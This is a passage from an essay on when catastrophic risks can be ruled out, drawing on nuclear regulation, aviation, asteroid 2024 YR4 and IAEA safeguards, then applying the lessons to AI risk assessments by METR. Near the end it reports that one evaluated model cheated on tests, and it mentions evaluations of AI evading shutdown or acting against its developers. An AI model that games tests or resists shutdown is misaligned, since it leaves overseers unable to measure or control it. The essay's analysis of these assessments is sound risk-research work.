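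The majority's prediction may have been right, but they had no analysis to support it, which was also the original complaint about Class 9.

### Cut-offs with numbers

The NRC conceded that its definition of Class 9 had been too imprecise to base decisions on. A numerical cut-off avoids that problem, provided someone can estimate the probability of the event. The American regulation 10 CFR 63.342 allows the safety assessment for the nuclear waste repository planned at Yucca Mountain in Nevada to leave out events with less than one chance in 100 million of occurring per year. An event at the cut-off would have about a one in 10,000 chance of occurring over 10,000 years, and about a 1% chance over a million years.

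Geologists can work with figures this small because rocks preserve a very long record. Specialists dated old volcanoes in the region and estimated the chance of molten rock reaching the repository at between one and two in 100 million per year. That was just above the cut-off, so the assessment had to include this hazard. No such record exists for what people will do thousands of years from now, so the regulators prescribed a standard scenario in which someone accidentally drills into the waste, and asked for its consequences rather than its probability.

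In aviation, American and European regulators require any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. They derived this figure from accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft might have 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance among them:

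(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) × (1 / 100) = 1 / 1,000,000,000

Engineers measure how often individual parts fail, in tests and in service, and calculate how often the failures would coincide, because no manufacturer can fly a prototype for a billion hours. Regulators also forbid designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is.

Data on how people respond to failures are much poorer than data on how parts fail. Boeing rated unwanted activation of one flight-control function on the 737 MAX as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would quickly correct the problem. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

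### Why an asteroid's odds rose before they fell

Astronomers recalculate an asteroid's risk whenever new observations arrive, so they don't need a permanent verdict. On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across. Automated systems soon found a small chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 and severely damage the area around the impact. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) reports that the agency's estimate of that chance reached 2.8% on 18 February 2025 and was down to 0.001% a week later.

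This is normal for the calculation, though it looks like a false alarm followed by a retreat. When the estimated impact probability peaked, ESA (2025) explained that as astronomers narrowed down where the asteroid could be in 2032, the Earth took up a larger fraction of the remaining region.

Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line 1.3 million kilometres long, with every point equally likely, and that the Earth, about 13,000 kilometres wide, lies on that line. The chance of a hit is 1%. New observations then cut the line to a third of its length. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%, although the asteroid hasn't changed course. Before those observations, there was a two-in-three chance that the shorter line would miss the Earth and the probability of a hit would fall to zero. Weighted by their likelihood, the two possible results average 1%, so a rise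 from 1% to 3% is no reason to expect another rise.

Astronomers had to work quickly because the asteroid was moving away and fading. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, count 504 observations from 63 stations in less than six months. A full moon stopped the work for about a week in February, and by then only large telescopes could see the asteroid. On 19 February, observations from the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved the estimated risk, and over the next few days other observations ruled out almost all the remaining orbits that led to Earth.

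### When an empty photograph counts

Astronomers also searched old photographs in case a telescope had caught the asteroid by chance. This had worked in 2004 for Apophis, a much larger asteroid whose estimated chance of hitting Earth briefly approached 3%. Within days, astronomers found it in images from three months before its discovery and ruled out that impact.

Astronomers can rule out an asteroid collision without knowing where the asteroid is. Only a narrow set of orbits leads to a collision, so they can calculate where an asteroid on one of them would be on a given night. If a sufficiently sensitive image of that spot, even an old one, shows nothing, they can exclude the collision. In July 2019 astronomers used the Very Large Telescope this way to rule out a collision with 2006 QV89, an asteroid they had not managed to find again.

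On 2 September 2016, a telescope in Arizona photographed the right spot to search for asteroid 2024 YR4. Several people later examined the four images and found nothing, but the asteroid would have been barely bright enough to appear in them. The Minor Planet Center's *Protocol for Negative Observations for Virtual Impactors* sets requirements that images must meet before the absence of an asteroid can remove a possible impact from the risk list. Micheli and colleagues report that these images did not meet them, so the search could not rule out an impact. The people searching badly wanted an answer, and having a rule already in place made it harder for them to read too much into a weak null result.

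### The Moon

By the time astronomers had ruled out an impact with Earth, the asteroid had some chance of hitting the Moon. Debris from a lunar impact could have endangered satellites. The James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid in May 2025, and the chance of a lunar impact rose from 3.8% to 4.3%. Wiegert, Brown and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* that these were probably the last observations possible before 2028.

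But Webb observed the asteroid again on 18 and 26 February 2026, when it was fainter than any near-Earth object detected before. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the asteroid will miss the centre of the Moon by 22,900 kilometres, give or take 800.

Their figures also show that the new images cut the standard error of the asteroid's predicted position in 2032, measured along one line, from 23,000 kilometres to 720 kilometres. The asteroid would hit the Moon if it fell within a stretch of that line about 2,600 kilometres wide. Before the new images, the odds of that were about 4%. Afterwards, the nearest point of the stretch was about 20,000 kilometres from the predicted position, or 28 standard errors. Three groups within the team measured the images by different methods and got consistent results. The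 new data also excluded any impact on the Earth for the next 100 years. NASA (2026) pointed out that the orbit had not changed and that astronomers now knew it better.

While the odds of a lunar impact were still about 4%, a separate search by Deen and Lam (2026), in *2024 YR4*, identified possible sightings of the asteroid in 2016 images from Palomar Observatory in California. These put the miss distance at about 22,000 kilometres, close to Webb's figure. Astronomers should be able to check both results in 2028, when the asteroid will again be visible from the ground.

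Few other hazards are this easy to track. The asteroid follows well-understood laws and has no intentions to conceal or change, and a single measurement of its position can settle whether it is a threat. Even so, de Wit and colleagues warn that new surveys will find many more small asteroids that soon become too faint for ground-based telescopes. Astronomers may then lack the telescope time to resolve every case.

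### Looking for what nobody declared

Nuclear inspectors have a harder task, because a government can hide what they are looking for. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons let the IAEA check that they are not using nuclear material to make any. At the end of each year the agency draws a conclusion about every country it inspects. *IAEA Safeguards*, by Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues, describes how the evidence behind these conclusions has changed.

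Before 1991, nuclear inspectors concentrated on the material that governments had declared. They had figures for how much missing material mattered, how soon they should notice the loss, and how likely they were to miss a diversion or raise a false alarm. They usually concluded that the declared material had stayed in peaceful use or that they had accounted for all of it. That conclusion could be true even if the country had a secret weapons programme, because it didn't cover undeclared material.

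Iraq was such a country. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors uncovered nuclear material and facilities that Iraq had never declared. Hibbs and colleagues note that the discovery raised no doubts about the checks on declared material. Inspectors had verified what Iraq declared without asking whether it had anything else. The IAEA conceded in its statement for 1991 that violations "could occur without detection by the Agency", particularly at undeclared sites.

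In February 1992 the IAEA's board confirmed that inspectors had to check whether countries' declarations were complete as well as correct. Existing agreements gave inspectors this right and duty, but the inspectors needed more evidence. In 1997 the board approved a model for an additional protocol, under which a country provides more information and lets inspectors visit more places. The agency also began to assess each country as a whole instead of one facility at a time.

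To do this, the agency uses acquisition path analysis, which means listing every technically feasible way a country could obtain material for a weapon and then trying to detect each step. Hibbs and colleagues give the example of a country with a declared uranium plant and a declared research reactor. The country might divert uranium from the plant, prepare it at a secret site, irradiate it in the reactor and extract plutonium at another secret site. Ordinary inspections might catch the diversion and the misuse of the reactor. To detect the two secret steps, the agency can take environmental samples, study published research and, where the protocol applies, visit more sites.

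The length of the path helps the inspectors because the country has to conceal every step. But a government that is good at hiding one step is likely to be good at hiding the others.

The analysis does not consider whether the country wants a weapon, so inspectors cannot dismiss a path because a government seems friendly. But the agency uses outside information, some of it from other governments. In 2012 some countries worried that this could lead to biased or politically motivated conclusions. After two years of discussion, member states called on the agency to keep strictly to the existing agreements and to consult each country about its approach. Fear of missing another secret programme can also distort judgement, as it did in the American estimate of Iraq's weapons in 2002.

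If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion and no sign of undeclared material or activities, it can draw its "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Its report for 1999 was the first to include such findings, for two countries. For 2024, the IAEA drew this conclusion for 75 of the 137 countries that had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol. For 61 others, it could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful activities. A 2026 statement by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) again counted 75 countries with the broader conclusion, and 63 that the agency was still evaluating.

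The broader conclusion is stronger than the null result it rests on. For declared facilities, the agency expresses its performance as a probability of detecting a diversion within a set time. Hibbs and colleagues found no clear equivalent for undeclared activities and asked the agency to explain how it measures its performance there. They also suggested that its annual reports should repeat a 2002 policy document's statement that all safeguards conclusions are subject to uncertainty. Both requests are reasonable, though an exact figure for undeclared activities may be impossible to calculate.

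The IAEA has much less evidence about some countries. Those with very little nuclear material can sign a protocol that suspends many of the usual checks. The original version suspends both the country's duty to send an initial report on its material and the IAEA's right to verify it. The IAEA says this significantly affects its ability to draw a credible conclusion about countries that still use that version.

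The IAEA can also decline to give an assurance. Iran had stockpiled more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the agency's head said the IAEA could not provide assurance that the country's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful until Iran helped to resolve the outstanding questions. This was not a finding that Iran was building a weapon. Iran still had to supply the missing evidence, whereas American regulators in 1971 had excused reactor builders from supplying any.

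## How strong the evidence must be, and when to reopen the question

People who study AI also disagree about whether those who dismiss a catastrophe must show that it won't happen, or whether those who warn of one must show that it might.

### The burden of proof

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argued that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was criticising an editorial in the journal *Nature* that had dismissed warnings about AI and human extinction as "fearmongering". Price took no side on whether the warnings were right, but he argued that the editors could not have had enough expertise to overrule leading AI researchers with the certainty that such a large danger requires.

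He noted that good institutions already adjust their standards to how serious a mistake would be. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack can be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is considered worse.

Price suggested the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude ceiling on the acceptable risk of extinction from AI. But nobody knows what the AI equivalent of a flight is, and one in 10 million per model release, per year and per century are very different standards. Airlines also make so many flights that their rate still produces several accidents a year.

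The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that people who want governments to restrict AI bear the burden of proof. They say a forecaster can support a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement. Insurers have records of past car accidents, and asteroid researchers have a record of small impacts and the physics to extrapolate from it. Forecasters of extinction by AI have neither past cases nor a reliable theory, so their numbers are guesses based on personal judgement. In a 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

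A good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Telling them apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. Someone who habitually rates one-in-a-million risks at 1% could therefore have an excellent record. Confident dismissals are also hard to check, because a forecaster who says one in a million when the truth is one in 10,000 will usually look right for thousands of forecasts.

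Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. They also assert that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that this claim is just as uncertain as the ones Narayanan and Kapoor criticise. The reader is right until they supply the argument they promised for it.

Much of this dispute arises because Price asks what it takes to stop worrying about a danger, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask what it takes to limit other people's freedom. A government could sensibly demand strong evidence both before it bans open-weight models and before it stops studying what they can do. Price's rule is the better guide to retiring a pathway, because retiring it means no longer studying it. The rule is a worse guide when guarding against a pathway means using filters that block legitimate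 research.

Price disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether experts' estimates count as evidence. He thinks decision-makers have to work with rough, contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000 per launch, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Two shuttles were lost in 135 missions, so the engineers' rough estimate was far more accurate than the official figure. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that those engineers knew a machine that already existed, whereas nobody has yet built the AI that people fear most.

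### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough loss makes any probability matter, people can demand whatever they like by describing a large enough loss. Philosophers call this objection Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger asks for a wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. If the victim finds the promise too improbable, the mugger offers a bigger reward.

Price calls the objection reasonable and gives two replies. The first is to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, since the mugger has none. The second is that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. That reply can't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard those probabilities as guesses. They also object to counting everyone who might ever be born as part of the loss, because preventing extinction would then be everyone's top priority,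 however unlikely extinction was.

Other replies don't depend on any estimate for AI. One is to assign a promise a lower probability the larger it is, because the mugger can easily add zeros. If a reward ten times as large is at most a tenth as likely, he gains nothing by raising it. This works well against strangers making wild promises but badly against physical hazards, since a dam doesn't become less likely to burst when more people move in below it.

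Another reply is to ignore every probability below a fixed cut-off, as the American rule for the Yucca Mountain waste repository does. The result then depends on how finely an analyst divides the danger. A thousand routes, each at half the cut-off, add up to 500 times the cut-off, but an analyst who checked them one by one would dismiss them all. The cut-off therefore has to apply to their total probability.

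### Separating ignorance from chance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks a single probability hides what decision-makers most need to know. Lohn asks how likely you are to roll a star on a six-sided die when you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

You know of one star, so the evidence supports a star to the extent of 1/6. He calls this Belief. Only two sides definitely have no star, so up to 4/6 could have one, and he calls this Plausibility. The gap between the two is ignorance. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. In general,

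probability = evidence for / (evidence for + evidence against)

A probability estimate leaves out ignorance, so very different states of knowledge can produce the same number. An expert who gives a 25% chance of extinction might think it mostly implausible, with 25% of the possible evidence pointing towards it and 75% against. Or the expert might hardly know anything, with 0.1% of the possible evidence for, 0.3% against and 99.6% unknown.

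Lohn shows that this could partly explain why, in one study, a group worried about AI gave extinction a 25% chance and a group of sceptics gave it 0.1%. Mathematically, both groups could have had the same evidence for extinction, with the sceptics claiming much more evidence against it. Nobody can tell, because the researchers asked only for probabilities. He proposes also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will occur and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it won't.

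The second of these matters more for ruling out a pathway. The householder who had never tested her water had no evidence either way, and nobody should rule out a pathway without evidence.

The method has weaknesses. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they are undecided about the rest, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If they are instead 85% and 80% certain that there will be no catastrophe, it is only 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for combining their judgments. Lohn admits that these rules can give strange results, that analysts have had more practice with probabilities, and that he is still trying to quantify the unknowable. Plausibility is also close to 100% for almost anything that nobody has studied. A high Plausibility can justify a study, but Narayanan and Kapoor would rightly reject it as grounds for a ban.

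### A break-even example

The break-even test for a safeguard also works for watching a pathway. Suppose that watching costs $20 million a year and would avert 5% of a $1 trillion loss. These figures are invented. Watching pays for itself when the yearly probability of the catastrophe is above

$20 million / (0.05 × $1 trillion) = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500

Changing one figure at a time moves the break-even point as follows.

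| Change to the invented example | Watching pays above a yearly probability of |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2,500 |
| Watching costs $2 million | 1 in 25,000 |
| Watching costs $200 million | 1 in 250 |
| Watching averts 50% of the loss | 1 in 25,000 |
| Watching averts 1% of the loss | 1 in 500 |
| The loss is $10 trillion | 1 in 25,000 |
| The loss is $100 billion | 1 in 250 |

The share of the loss averted is probably the easiest figure to get wrong, because watching reduces the loss only if someone acts on the warning. The 5% might come from multiplying a 50% chance of noticing the danger early, a 20% chance that someone then acts in time, and a response that halves the damage. If nobody has the authority to act, the share is zero and watching wastes money, however likely the catastrophe is.

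If experts' estimates of the risk ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 a year, the answer would be to watch despite their disagreement, because the whole range is above the break-even point. If the estimates ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the next step would be research to narrow the range. Even a calculated risk of one in a billion might not settle the matter, because the calculation could be flawed.

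Giving a pathway a lower priority can be better than retiring it, because a small monitoring programme can be worth its cost even when the full one isn't. At a yearly probability of 1 in 5,000, the full programme would avert an expected loss of $10 million, which is less than it costs. A small programme that cost $2 million and averted 2% of the expected loss would avert $4 million.

### What each kind of argument has to show

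The table below sets out the evidence for each decision. Entries marked P follow existing practice in at least one field, and those marked I are inferences from past cases with no official standard behind them. Every entry assumes that the claim states its outcome, actor and period.

| Argument | Enough to retire the pathway | Enough only for a lower priority | Not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | Natural law blocks every route, with a margin (P) | Every route needs a material that governments guard and inspect (P) | One method cannot work (I) |
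| Missing skill | The actors cannot learn, hire or automate the skill within the period (I) | Similar actors tried and failed, and no new tool does the hard step (I) | Nobody has attacked yet (I) |
| Stronger defence | Several independent protections have capacity to spare, and operators keep testing them (P) | Defenders repair well-kept systems before attackers can exploit them (I) | Defenders expect to have better tools (I) |
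| Failed search | The search met a standard, set in advance, for what it should have found (P) | The search excludes a large danger but not a moderate one (I) | Testers found nothing and cannot say what they would have missed (I) |
| Weak AI model | The model fails easier versions of the task after strong elicitation, the margin covers later progress, and the developer can withdraw the model (I) | A cautious projection keeps models below the danger level for some months (P) | Staff doubt that the model could do it (I) |
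| Low probability | Long records or tests put the total below a published cut-off (P) | The risk justifies a cheap watch but not a full one (I) | Officials call the risk very small and give no analysis (P) |

The P entries for natural law and for independent protections come from practical elimination. The P entry for failed searches comes from the rule astronomers use for old photographs, and the cut-offs come from nuclear waste and aviation. The last entry is a lesson American regulators learned from bad experience, when they abandoned the Class 9 accident category.

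Hardly any deliberate attack would ever qualify for retirement under these standards. For trained scientists and governments, the argument that attackers lack the skill doesn't currently justify even a lower priority. But where a lower priority is justified, it frees most of the money. In the invented example, moving from the full watch to the small one saves $18 million of the $20 million.

The grades in the table apply to arguments, and a weak argument can still have a true conclusion. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR graded the reasoning behind each claim separately from whether it agreed with the claim.

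### Triggers, expiry dates and owners

A reopening trigger is an observation, named in advance, that puts a retired pathway back under study. It must be visible, someone must be looking for it, and it must be likely to appear well before any harm. "AI becomes dangerous" meets none of these conditions. "An open-weight model passes a specified test" is much better, provided someone runs the test on each new model.

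The best trigger for reopening the question is a sign that the assumption most likely to fail has failed. If a pathway was ruled out because one step takes rare manual skill, the trigger could be a company offering a machine that does the step. If it was ruled out because defenders patch quickly, the trigger could be patches usually taking longer than the time open-weight models need to catch up with the leading models.

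An expiry date on a rule-out covers changes nobody anticipated. When the date arrives, the rule-out lapses unless someone renews it with fresh evidence. A calculation from the laws of nature may need only an occasional check for mistakes, while a claim about what amateurs can do might need review every year or two. Astronomers hardly need expiry dates when they rule out an asteroid impact, because they recalculate the risk with each new observation.

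A retired pathway also needs an owner, a named person or office that keeps the original reasoning, watches for the triggers and can restart the work. An owner with a deadline might have finished PHP's stalled repair sooner. The National Academies' list of developments that should prompt a new assessment is a good precedent for the triggers. Requiring all three together is an inference from cases like these.

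People can also disagree about whether a trigger has gone off. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A plausible crossing should be enough to reopen a question, because reopening it only commits people to study it again. If each unnecessary review cost $500,000, another invented figure, four a year would still cost a tenth as much as the full watch.

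### Why verdicts on AI age quickly

A test of an AI model measures what a given amount of money can buy on a given date, and the price is falling fast. In Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score falls about 13-fold a year across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, reaching 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

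Suppose that a dangerous task is closed to small groups only because the AI work would cost them ten times what they can afford. If the cost of that work falls at the same rate, the margin lasts for

log(10) / log(13) = 0.9 years

or about 11 months. Even a hundredfold margin would last less than two years.

The same budget also buys more attempts. Someone who could afford one attempt this year could afford 13 next year. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 10% to about 75%.

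Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls about 75-fold a year when AI first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The tenfold margin would therefore last only about six months for an ability that AI had just acquired. A separate study, *The Price of Progress* (2025), estimated a slower fall of five to ten times a year, in which case the margin would last 12 to 17 months. Benchmark costs are also an imperfect guide to the cost of real work, which includes failed attempts and people to check the results. Those costs may fall more slowly.

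AI gets cheaper mainly because companies release newer models that do the same work for less. A broad claim, such as "small groups cannot afford this", therefore goes out of date before a verdict on one particular model, which lower prices don't make false. Verdicts also change when companies learn more about their own systems, as happened at Anthropic after it discovered the missing filters. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that a second rating, for AI that acts against its developers' intentions in high-stakes settings, also rose from "very low" to "low" between the February and August reports.

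### A verdict from November 2025

METR put an explicit time limit on its November 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, concluding that two dangers were unlikely for the next six months if progress stayed on trend. The first was AI that made AI researchers more than ten times as fast or otherwise set off an explosion in capability. The second was AI that could obtain computers and money, keep them and evade shutdown without human help.

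The argument rested on the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in hours of a human expert's work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was about 2 hours 42 minutes. METR projected the trend forward using aggressive assumptions and got a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought even 20 hours would be too short for either danger. It added that AI agents did worse in messy real settings than on tests, and that some agents that solved hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

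By the standards in the table, this was a good argument for a lower priority, because METR named the dangers and the period, left a margin, and listed the assurances from OpenAI it relied on. It was not enough for retirement, because METR had not verified those assurances, the 20-hour limit was a judgement, and METR said it could not rule out a sudden break in the trend. METR hoped to set up ways to catch such a break early, but it named no observation that would lead it to withdraw the verdict before the six months ended.

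A natural trigger for reopening the question would have been any company's model coming close to the worst case, which happened within four months. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By 5 March she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative.

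The time-horizon measure then stopped working. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its next evaluation of an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, under 26 June 2026, about five weeks after the six months ended. Sol cheated on the tests more than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. METR (2026) got a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and it considered neither figure robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it now relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

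Losing a measure should therefore also reopen the question, even if every earlier reading was reassuring. Later work has not fully restored the lost measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

METR's original conclusion appears to have held for its six months, since nobody has credibly reported a tenfold speed-up in that time. But the question is open again. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's later estimate that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from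 AI doing research. Doubling the pace of progress isn't directly comparable to making researchers ten times faster, because progress also depends on things like computing power. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.
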